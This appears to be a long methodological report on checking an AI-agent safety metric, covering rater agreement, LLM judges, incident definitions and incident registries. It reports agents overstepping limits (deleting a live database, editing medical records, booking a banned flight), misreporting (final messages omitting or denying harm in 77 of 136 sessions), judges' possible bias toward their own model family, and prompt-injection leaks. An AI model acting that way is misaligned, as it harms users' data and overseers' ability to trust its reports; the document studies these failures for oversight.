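In the mostly safe sample, the raters agreed on 180 of the 200 traces. If each had labelled traces at random while marking the same share unsafe, they would have agreed on about 177. Nearly all of their agreement comes from the large number of safe traces. When one rater calls a trace unsafe, the other agrees 2 times out of 12 in this sample, compared with 30 times out of 40 in the mixed sample.

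Some researchers consider it a defect of kappa that a dominant category can lower it even when raters agree at a high rate. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, therefore reports percentage agreement. The effect is a good reason not to compare kappas from samples with different base rates. But a company that wants to find unsafe traces needs its raters to agree about those traces, and in the mostly safe sample they don't. The easiest solution is to publish the four counts with both statistics.

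A kappa based on so few unsafe traces is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.81 in the mixed sample and from −0.10 to 0.32 in the mostly safe one. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with incident data and found a kappa of 0.20. It gives more weight to the interval than to this estimate, because the interval included zero and the data therefore can't rule out chance-level agreement.

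Weighted kappa is for two raters using an ordered scale. It gives each pair of ratings a penalty w, which is zero when they match and grows with the distance between them:

weighted κ = 1 − (sum of w × observed share) ÷ (sum of w × share expected by chance)

Weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the distance between the two ratings (linear weights) or by the square of that distance (quadratic weights). With quadratic weights, the penalty is 1 when the raters give a 2 and a 3, and 9 when they give a 1 and a 4. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses quadratic weights for harm severity. Weighted kappa can be low even when ratings are close. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts ranked the fitness for release of add-on skills for medical research agents. They were within one rank of each other 74.7% of the time, but the linear weighted kappa was only 0.27.

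Weighted agreement statistics assume that the categories have a single order and that the gaps between them are known. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns against using them for a scale on which "below target" and "above target" were opposite failures. *AI Harmonics* (2025) makes a related point about harm. People may agree that bodily injury is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than inconvenience, yet disagree about how large the gaps are. Reporting agreement with both linear and quadratic weights shows how much the result depends on the choice of weights.

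Krippendorff's alpha (α) works for any number of raters and has versions for ordered and unordered categories. It also allows missing ratings, so it suits a panel on which each engineer rates only some of the traces.

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

For the steps that Modgil's annotators flagged, α = 1 − (0.2738 ÷ 0.2874) = 0.047. Jafari and colleagues use the conventional thresholds, under which an α of 0.80 indicates good agreement and ratings with an α below 0.67 are too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

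Unlike Spearman's rho, alpha falls if one rater is always harsher than the others, even when they all put the traces in the same order. The two statistics diverged for this reason in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026). A consistently harsh rater matters little if the company only wants to rank versions, but is a problem if it wants to count the sessions that pass a severity threshold. The same paper notes that pooling different kinds of task can raise alpha by widening the spread of scores, even if the raters are no better. The company should therefore report agreement separately for file edits and database changes.

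### How consistently experts judge AI behaviour

Published results range from good agreement to none. The studies used different statistics and asked different questions, so the figures in this table don't form a ranking.

| Study | Raters | Items | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 2 product-operations professionals | 198 outputs from phone agents | Safe, unsafe or neither | κ, 95% interval 0.69 to 0.85 |
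| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 2 experts | 52 posts about AI misbehaviour | Scheming score, 0 to 9 | Quadratic weighted κ 0.70 |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* | 2 people | Episodes from real coding sessions | Severity of damage | 71% exact agreement |
| *MedSkillAudit* | 2 experts | 75 agent skills | Fitness for release | Linear weighted κ 0.27 |
| *Farsight* | 7, with 3 per item | 895 possible harms of AI applications | Severity, 4 points | Mean quadratic weighted κ 0.09 |
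| Modgil | 3 trained annotators | 56 steps of one trace | Where to intervene | α 0.047 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 chatbot replies | Severity of possible harm, 5 points | α −0.001 |

Experts seem to find it easier to classify an incident than to judge how bad it was. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), coders independently classified 150 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the category of harm but only moderate on whether an incident was a worst case. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found that questions about cause and about severity of damage were among the hardest for both people and language models, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the questions themselves.

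The highest and lowest agreement figures should both be treated with some caution. Shaffer Shane and colleagues deliberately included clear examples of scheming and posts with none, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Their score also combines how serious the behaviour was with how convincing the evidence was. Modgil's result comes from a single trace, and picking the exact step at which to intervene is harder than judging a whole run. The psychiatrists' near-zero alpha is more worrying, because they had detailed anchors and a 90-minute training session. However, one of them gave an average severity score of 4.73 out of 5, and ratings clustered at one end of a scale lower alpha, just as a shortage of unsafe traces lowers kappa.

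*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* is the only paper that measures how far people agree on the severity of what agents did in real use. It provides limited evidence, since it compares just two raters, who agreed 71% of the time.

### The record of CVSS

Software security has more experience with severity ratings. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an industry standard for grading software flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attack needs a user to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score with a label from "none" to "critical".

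For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to each rate four flaws from a set of eight. One of CVSS's eight questions, called "scope", is whether a flaw in one component can affect others. Users split about 60/40 on each of the five flaws for which the study tested this question. Finn's coefficient, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was between 0.04 and 0.08. Owiredu-Ashley's level 4 depends on a similar question about whether an effect reaches shared data, so it would need especially clear anchors.

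Nine months later, 59 of the users rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% changed at least one severity label. Overall, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed. The researchers had picked flaws and questions that experts considered difficult, so everyday ratings are probably more consistent. But Wunder and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi in which 38% of ratings had a different severity label from the one in the US National Vulnerability Database.

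Years of experience with CVSS didn't measurably affect how often users answered correctly, but consulting the official documentation helped. About 30% of the users had never read it. Some also worked backwards from their own opinion, including one who chose an answer arbitrarily because it produced the low score that seemed right. Breaking severity into smaller questions therefore doesn't guarantee consistency, particularly if raters can see the resulting score as they go.

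### Error, missing context and different values

Having raters score some traces twice helps to distinguish error from real differences of opinion. If raters contradict their own earlier ratings without new information, differing values can't fully explain the disagreement between raters. In the drug-discovery evaluation, annotators answered some questions twice. The weighted kappa between their first and second answers was 0.69, not much higher than the average of 0.59 between different annotators, so a good part of the disagreement was probably noise.

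Clearer anchors and averaging over more raters both reduce noise. The psychiatrists' severity ratings had a reliability (the share of variation that reflects real differences between replies) of 0.19 for a single rater and 0.41 for the average of three. Even a perfect metric would therefore correlate with the three-rater average at only about √0.41 = 0.64. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 18 such raters, assuming their disagreements are random.

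Disagreement caused by missing context needs a different remedy. In the CVSS study, participants complained of missing context 67 times for the questions about a flaw's impact, but only three times for the question about user interaction. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) had annotators label 200 coding-agent traces, partly for whether the agent changed files or settings beyond what its task required. Under its guidelines, annotators had to judge only what the log showed. This should improve agreement because nobody has to guess, but the ratings exclude anything the log doesn't record. The company could instead tell the engineers when payroll runs and ask them to rate again. If their ratings converge, missing context was causing the disagreement.

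Neither remedy removes disagreement about values. The psychiatrists also rated how clearly each reply conveyed the limits of an AI system. One of them gave a 2 out of 5 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted every reply to state that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their ratings of 2 and 4 gives a 3, which represents neither view. A stricter rubric that required the explicit statement would have raised agreement, but only because the rubric's author had settled the question for everyone.

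An engineer might give the billing trace a low severity rating because nothing broke, while an auditor might rate it high because the agent didn't mention the shared file. Asking them to rate damage and concealment separately would remove some of this disagreement, since they may be answering different questions. If a gap remains, the company should compare its metric with each group's ratings separately. An out-of-scope change rate that tracks only the engineers' ratings would support a claim about damage, but not one about honesty.

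## Checking an automated judge against the experts

Experts can rate a few hundred traces, but a company may want a score for every session, and an LLM judge makes scoring on that scale practical. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) paid students to label traces from a benchmark of simulated work tasks, and the students spent roughly 90 seconds on each trace. At that pace, one person would need about 640 hours to label all 25,728 traces the benchmark produced.

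Rules cost even less, but they miss some kinds of failure. Jia and colleagues scored each trace with a program that looks for calls to tools defined as unsafe and an LLM judge that reads the whole trace. In scenarios about human supervision, such as those where an agent resists correction, the judge usually flagged more traces than the program, probably because such failures don't have to involve a tool defined as unsafe. Likewise, a rule can easily detect that the coding agent edited payroll's date file, but not that its final report was misleading.

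### Held-out labels and a full confusion table

A fair test of a judge uses held-out labels, meaning expert labels that played no part in choosing the judge or writing its prompt. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, studied agents that break a rule because obeying it would mean failing the task. Their judge, GPT-4o, uses a scale of 0 to 5 to score how far an agent's reasoning makes excuses for a violation. They revised its prompt using 50 ambiguous traces, then compared its scores on 300 traces with the majority view of three annotators. The two agreed 92.3% of the time. Jiang and Tang do not say whether the 300 traces included any of the 50. Even if the 300 included all 50, and the judge agreed with the annotators on every one, agreement on the other 250 would be about 91%. An overlap of 50 traces would matter much more in a test of 100.

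An overall agreement figure does not separate missed harm from false alarms, so the company needs the full table of counts, called a confusion table. This is the table for the invented sample of 200 sessions described earlier, which included every session the judge flagged with a rating of 2 or more.

| | Experts say unsafe | Experts say safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged (all 25 labelled) | 20 | 5 |
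| Judge did not flag (175 labelled) | 2 | 173 |
| Judge did not flag (scaled up to 975) | 11 | 964 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 193 of the 200 labelled sessions (96.5%) and catches 20 of the 22 unsafe ones (91%). But the experts read only some of the unflagged sessions, so the two missed sessions have to be scaled up to represent all the unflagged ones. This gives about 31 unsafe sessions in total, of which the judge catches 20. Its sensitivity (also called recall) is therefore about 64%, and its specificity is about 99.5%.

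The sensitivity is very uncertain because it depends on just two missed sessions. The 975 unflagged sessions could include about 3 to 40 unsafe ones (95% confidence interval), so the sensitivity could be from 33% to 87%. Labelling more of the unflagged sessions would narrow this range.

The company should also break down the misses by severity and type of failure. If both missed sessions involved scripts that wrote to the customer database, the judge may be poor at detecting one of the most damaging mistakes the agent can make. Severe cases are rare, so the experts may have to search for them. A judge that catches all 20 severe traces in a test could still miss up to 14% of severe traces in general, at 95% confidence.

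### Agreement between judges and people

Disagreement between people limits how closely any judge can match them. For the validation of ForesightSafety-SAGE, four students with a background in AI worked in two pairs to label 160 traces safe or unsafe. Both members of a pair labelled each of their traces independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. They agreed on 128 traces (80.0%). The judge, GPT-5.4, matched an individual student's label in 250 of 320 comparisons (78.1%). On the 128 traces where the students agreed, it matched their shared label 109 times (85.2%).

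On each of the 32 disputed traces, one student chose "safe" and the other "unsafe", so any judge would have matched exactly one of them. This accounts for the 250 matches:

2 × 109 + 32 = 250

A judge that matched every label the students shared could have had at most 2 × 128 + 32 = 288 matches out of 320, so the highest possible agreement was 90%. GPT-5.4 agreed with a student almost as often as another student did. This is a good result for the judge, but agreement with students is a weak standard because they were not experts in the simulated jobs and read quickly. Jia and colleagues report only agreement, so the judge's sensitivity and specificity remain unknown.

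The 85.2% figure excludes a fifth of the traces, presumably the hardest. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also excluded disputed traces when it tested DeepSeek-R1 as a judge of agents on long computer tasks. Two annotators labelled 216 traces as safe, unsafe or failed runs without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Jia and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Traces labelled by two people | 160 | 216 |
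| Traces on which the people agreed | 128 | 210 |
| Traces on which the judge matched the agreed label | 109 | 202 |
| Agreement without the disputed traces | 85.2% | 96.2% |
| Agreement with disputed traces counted as errors | 68.1% | 93.5% |

Dropping the disputed traces makes little difference for LPS-Bench, because there were only six. It matters far more for SAGE, where the two ways of counting differ by 17 points. Counting every disputed trace as an error is too harsh, since the judge may have been right. Comparing the judge with individual raters is fairer, and a company should report that comparison alongside the figure for agreed traces.

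Some of the high agreement in LPS-Bench comes from the choice of traces. On the full benchmark, the judge, DeepSeek-R1, rated most runs by two of the three sampled agents, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2, as unsafe. A judge that always answered "unsafe" might therefore have matched about two-thirds of the labels in the sample. DeepSeek-R1 did much better, at 96%, but the same agreement would be unimpressive on the company's sessions, because about 97% of them are safe and a judge could match that share by always answering "safe".

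Agreement can also rise when people review labels with the judge's verdict in view. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested chat assistants rather than agents, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. The judge matched human safety labels for 269 of 300 conversations (89.7%), but the researchers counted the matches after inspecting the disagreements one by one. They don't report the agreement before this inspection or how many labels they changed, so the inspection could have raised agreement a lot or not at all.

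Disagreements are worth inspecting because people overlook things. But when the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", every disputed label that a reviewer changes becomes a match with the judge, while mistakes that the judge and the expert share go unnoticed. In an invented example, if they initially agreed on 250 of 300 traces and a reviewer reversed 19 of the expert's 50 disputed labels, agreement would rise from 83% to 90%. It would be fairer to have a second expert, who can't see the verdicts, check the disagreements along with a random sample of the agreements.

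The company can also keep ambiguous traces in the test and label them under two standards. ASSEBench, a dataset of 2,293 annotated records of agent behaviour for testing judges, has strict and lenient standards for ambiguous cases. It accompanies AgentAuditor, a method that is meant to improve judges by giving them similar past cases with worked reasoning. For the billing trace, a strict standard might count any edit outside the folder as unsafe, while a lenient one might count only edits that the agent left in place. Testing the judge under both would show which standard its scores follow.

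### Missed harm and false failures

Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, found much larger errors. They gave agents real tools in a sandbox, including a browser and a command line, and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judge could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "failure", the last meaning the agent never reached the point where it could do harm. Two experts labelled a random sample of 100 traces from GPT-4o and agreed with each other 94% of the time.

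| Labels from | Safe | Unsafe | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.6% | 71.7% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.7% | 35.9% | 42.4% |
| Small model trained to judge agent safety | 18.5% | 81.5% | Not an option |

GPT-4.1 labelled 35.9% of the traces unsafe, compared with 71.7% for the experts, so it caught at most about half of the traces that the experts called unsafe. It often treated a login error or a failed tool call as a sign that the agent had made no progress, although the agent had recovered and carried on. It also missed harm when an agent called the tools to carry out an unsafe request without agreeing to it in words. The small trained model disagreed with the experts on 26.1% of traces, compared with 39.1% for GPT-4.1, though it had one fewer label to choose from.

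GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer judges are probably better, but they can still disagree sharply about particular kinds of failure. Jia and colleagues compared four LLM judges, and most pairs agreed on more than 85% of traces. One type of scenario tests whether an agent leaves enough of a record for people to find out later what went wrong. Llama-4-Maverick labelled 85.0% of these traces unsafe, its highest rate for any of the 16 risk types, whereas GPT-5.4's rate for this type was among its lower ones. Humans labelled an average of only ten traces per type, too few to establish which judge was more accurate.

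### Panels of judges and bias towards their own family

Using several judges limits the influence of any one of them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduced ODCV-Bench, which takes one judge from each of four developers: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.20. In one scenario, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify and the agent can edit the medical records. Each judge scores each run from 0 to 5, where 3 or more means an intentional violation. The benchmark reports the share of runs with a median score of at least 3.

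With an even number of judges, the median is the average of the middle two scores. When two of four judges score a run as an intentional violation, the outcome therefore depends on the exact scores. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5 have a median of 2.5, which does not count as a violation, while scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5 have a median of 3, which does. Such even splits made up only 3.5% of runs. Krippendorff's alpha for the full scores was 0.81, so the panel was fairly consistent. The judges could still make the same errors, which only a comparison with experts would reveal.

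A threshold also discards information about severity. As an agent, Llama-4-Maverick had fewer violating runs than GPT-5.5 (16.2% against 21.2%) but a higher average score (1.68 against 0.71). Careless behaviour scores no more than 2 on this scale, so it raises the average without affecting the violation rate. A company that worries about accidents as well as deliberate violations should look at both measures.

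A judge may also be lenient towards its own model or others from the same developer. ODCV-Bench therefore leaves out each judge's scores for its own runs. Including them would have changed the classification of 6 of 318 runs (1.9%) and would not have affected the ranking. Scores for other models from the same developer still count, so GPT-5.5 helped to judge gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which also come from OpenAI.

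Even a slight bias in the judge can decide a close ranking. In DailySafe, Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge and also had the highest safety score, 92.65%, just ahead of GPT-6 Sol with 92.48%. But a high score from a related judge does not prove bias. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in ODCV-Bench, where only other developers' models judged it. Jiang and Tang warn that a judge may favour reasoning similar to its own, but in their basic setup, GPT-4o scored reasoning from five models and gave its own the worst average score.

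The company can test for this bias by comparing the judge's error rates on expert-labelled traces from its own model family and from other models. Suppose the judge misses 25% of unsafe traces from its own family but only 10% of those from other models (invented figures). If an agent from each group behaves unsafely in 4% of sessions, the judge would flag 3.0% of sessions for the related agent and 3.6% for the unrelated one, before counting false alarms.

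### Judging without the agent's reasoning

Some logs leave out an agent's reasoning, so a judge sees only its messages and tool calls. This mostly affects judgements about intent. On Jiang and Tang's scale, an agent that breaks a rule because it forgot about it scores 2, while one that argues that the goal justifies breaking the rule scores 5. In one of their cases, a user had to be in Tokyo by 09:00, but a rule banned air travel and the fastest train would have arrived five hours late. The agent reasoned that it "must prioritize the user's arrival" and decided to book a flight as an exception. A judge that saw only the booking could not tell whether the agent had broken the rule deliberately or forgotten it.

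An agent's reasoning matters less for the out-of-scope change rate, which depends on what the agent changed. The reasoning can also mislead a judge, since an agent may give a plausible excuse that had little to do with its choice. GPT-4.1 missed harm that agents never acknowledged, which suggests that judges can rely too heavily on an agent's words. To measure the effect of the reasoning, the company could run its judge on the same traces with and without it and compare both sets of verdicts with the expert labels.

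### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Once the company knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true rate from the rate of flags. The judge flags some of the unsafe sessions and, by mistake, some of the safe ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

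Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the company tries another judge, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98, and it flags 3% of the next month's sessions (invented figures). Then

true rate = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 1.2%

In 1,000 sessions, about 12 would be unsafe. The judge would catch about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 20 of the other 988, so only about a third of its flags would be right. The correction improves the estimate of the rate, but it can't identify which flags are wrong.

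When unsafe sessions are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. With a specificity of 0.99 instead of 0.98, the corrected rate would be 2.4%, and with 0.97 it would be zero. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.70 would raise the corrected rate only to 1.5%. The experts therefore need to label many safe traces as well as unsafe ones. Even if they label 500 safe traces and the judge wrongly flags 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 0.964 to 0.989. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to 2.3%, even if the sensitivity and the observed rate were known exactly.

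The formula also assumes that the expert labels are correct. If experts disagreed as often as the students did, the company could hardly know whether the specificity was 0.98 or 0.97. The correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator approaches zero as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1.

A more common problem is that the judge's error rates differ between the test and deployment. Test traces often contain obvious violations, while those in deployment may be subtle. If the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.85 in the test to 0.50 in deployment, the true rate in the example would be 2.1%, not 1.2%. The false alarm rate can also change, for instance if engineers start using a build tool and the judge mistakes its use for an unauthorised edit.

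A judge's error rate can also differ between agents. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted the tasks in which the judge answered "safe" although a rule had detected actual harm. These were 5.7% of tasks for GPT-4o and 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 caused more harm of the kind the rules detect, but not enough to explain the whole gap. Applying the same correction to both agents would therefore make Claude Sonnet 4 look safer than it was.

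The company can avoid relying on the judge's old error rates by having experts label a fresh sample from each month and each version, including sessions that the judge did not flag. The earlier estimate of 31 unsafe sessions in 1,000 came from such a sample. It required no assumption about the judge's sensitivity or specificity, because the judge only affected which sessions the experts were more likely to read.

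## Building an incident record to test against

Expert ratings and a well-tested judge can establish that the out-of-scope change rate counts the right behaviour. The company also predicts that versions with a higher rate will have more harmful incidents per 100,000 sessions. To test that prediction, it also needs a list of incidents and a count of the sessions in which they could have happened.

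The incident record must be compiled without using the metric it will test. If engineers look for damage only in sessions that the LLM judge flagged, they will find more incidents in agent versions with more flags, and the metric will seem to predict harm even if it doesn't.

### Official definitions and reporting duties

On October 16, 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. They were NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The guidance calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies,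 controls or security measures. These must set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight, and can be explicit or implicit.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Harm from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, therefore doesn't count as uninstructed. This definition is reasonable for guidance about agents that depart from their task on their own, but a company that adopted it would have no incidents to test an attack benchmark such as InjecAgent against.

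A control incident also doesn't require harm. The agencies define a "near-miss" as an event that never became a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. In the running example, many events count as near misses because the agent crossed a boundary without known harm. Under the federal definition, they would be full incidents. The OECD instead separates incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to it, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains.

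State law covers far fewer events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". An analysis by the California State Assembly lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
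- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this

Only the last kind can occur without harm. Catastrophic risk means 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or over $1 billion in theft or damage, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The table applies the federal and Californian definitions to four events.

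| Event | Known harm | Federal control incident | California critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a live customer database during a ban on changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hostile email makes an office assistant leak customer records | Yes | No, because an adversary directed it | No |
| An agent under test tries to plant malicious code in a real project, but the maintainer refuses it | No | Yes | Only if it also deceived its developer to get round controls |
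| The coding agent edits payroll's date file, then restores it | No | Probably not significant enough | No |

If the company records all four, with separate columns for harm, attacker and boundary crossed, it can count incidents under any of these definitions without rereading the cases.

Developers in California have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will give developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one did, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

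These reports will be little help in validating a metric. A New York report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. That list does not include the number of sessions the model ran. California's annual reports, the first due on January 1, 2027, will combine and anonymise the cases, as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reported. Outside analysts will therefore not be able to match an incident to a model version.

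The reporting rules may soon cover more incidents. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The resulting recommendations, which he released on November 18, propose broader incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), but they are not yet law.

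### Where to find incidents

| Source | What it records | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Public catalogues | Events from news stories, security advisories and research, with links to the evidence | Unpublished events, the amount of use and often the model version |
| Developers' internal monitoring | Full traces and the number of runs | Effects in other organisations' systems, and anything the developer keeps private |
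| Evaluators' disclosures | Test conditions, the number of runs and what the agents did | Ordinary use with normal safeguards |
| Legally required reports | The gravest events, with a date and short description | Most data loss, the amount of use and public details of single cases |

An evaluator's reported incident rate can be a poor guide to deployment even when we know the exact number of test runs. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs (8.2%), with 19 separate actions and no known harm. But the institute had given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards to find out what they were capable of.

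Developers choose which cases to publish and how to count them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga says four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, while his own count from lab reports and other documents is over 80. He points out that a developer can see which tools its agent called, but only the organisation that received those calls can see what they did.

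For the out-of-scope change rate, the company should therefore start with its own restored backups, support tickets and database audit logs. These sources record damage whether or not the metric flagged the session, and the company can count the sessions. Public catalogues are more useful for finding types of failure the company hasn't experienced yet.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed public catalogue of agent failures so far. A search of 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, found 602 candidate events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

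Each record needed a source that the team could open and a quotation that established the event. The team left another 52 leads out of the statistics because they lacked this support. Two people checked every record, but the second could see the first one's labels, so we don't know how often they would have agreed independently. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

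The registry separates realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. An example of realised harm is from July 2025, when a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to make changes. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists this as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

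Whether a record involves realised harm depends almost entirely on how the event became public.

| How the event came to light | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researcher or vendor disclosed a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All records | 487 | 184 |

Some of these records concern systems such as self-driving vehicles, or cases in which a person acted on an AI's advice. Kumar and colleagues mainly analyse the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm.

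The 24% figure is the share of records with realised harm (81 of 336), not the probability that an agent failure causes harm, and it depends on which kinds of records were collected. The records consist of 94 real attacks and safety failures, 78 of them with realised harm, and 242 disclosures and demonstrations, only three of them with realised harm. If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations with the same results, the share would have fallen to 84 out of 578, or about 15%, without any agent becoming safer. A single research website supplied 75 of the records, none with realised harm, and without them the share would be 31%.

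The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent, so these records can't establish that autonomy increases risk, though it may well do so. Realised harm appears in 54% of records about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about assistants, but the two groups contain different mixes of records. Real attacks and safety failures make up 33 of the 59 records about autonomous agents and only 7 of the 83 about assistants. Among safety failures alone, there was realised harm in 13 of 16 cases with autonomous agents and all four with assistants.

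Kumar and colleagues say the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates. It contains events that someone chose to publish, and nobody knows how many agent runs they came from. Incidents that safeguards prevented rarely make the news, and a campaign with thousands of victims gets one record, as does an event with one victim.

### Checking the reports

A published report may also be wrong. ROGUE-AI, a project at Texas A&M University, rebuilds reported incidents as offline tests, so its developers first had to establish what happened. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents compared 253 reports with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own investigation or the victim's account. If the agents couldn't confirm a source, a person decided what to do.

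The check confirmed 168 reports as recorded (66%) and another 76 after a correction (30%). Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two reports blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

Most corrections concerned a number, a date or the name of a model. Errors in these details can change the result of a validation study. In the earlier invented comparison, version A had 8 incidents per 100,000 sessions and version B had 5, contrary to the metric's prediction. Suppose each version ran 100,000 sessions, and two of the incidents attributed to A had the wrong date and belonged to B. The correct counts would then be 6 for A and 7 for B, and the comparison would support the metric.

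Even a confirmed report may be incomplete, because public reports rarely include the model version, the system prompt or the conversation before the harmful action. The agent's own account is no substitute. When ROGUE-AI reran incidents with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

### Real harm and demonstrated attacks

After verification, 199 incidents met ROGUE-AI's other conditions, including that an action the agent chose caused the harm. Of these, 72 involved harm in the wild and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products. The other 38 came from vendors' evaluations and reports of attack campaigns.

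| | Harm in the wild | Demonstrated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 72 | 89 |
| With an attacker | 10 | 88 |
| Without an attacker | 62 | 1 |
| Caused by prompt injection | 2 | 76 |

In real-world incidents, agents most often caused harm because they acted on the wrong target (23 cases) or were allowed to do something drastic without a check (21). The most common result was data loss (32 cases). The coding agent's edit to payroll's date file is much closer to these failures than to a prompt injection.

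The contrast is unlikely to come from labelling errors. Another model labelled the 72 cases without seeing the original labels and agreed in 66 of them on whether there was an attacker. Even if the original labels had missed an attacker in all six disputed cases, 56 of the 72 would still have had no attacker.

Uneven discovery could partly explain the low share of harm attributed to attackers. People soon notice a missing database, but they may never notice that an agent has leaked a customer list to an attacker. Defences may also be stopping many attacks. The figures are good evidence that ordinary mistakes cause real damage, but not that attackers account for only 14% of the harm.

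### Auditing what a benchmark covers

An incident record can reveal gaps in a benchmark even when it can't be used to estimate how often failures occur. The analyst labels each incident and test case with the same few properties, such as the kind of system and what triggered the failure, then looks for combinations that appear in the incidents but not in the tests.

Kumar and colleagues did this for InjecAgent, a benchmark that pairs each of 17 tools a user might call with each of 62 attacks, giving 1,054 cases. The registry sorts incidents into twelve attack surfaces, or kinds of system through which things can go wrong, and InjecAgent's cases fall into three of them.

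| Attack surface | InjecAgent cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistants | 434 | 41.2% |
| Browser agents | 434 | 41.2% |
| Coding agents | 186 | 17.6% |
| The other nine, including multi-agent systems and memory stores | 0 | 0% |

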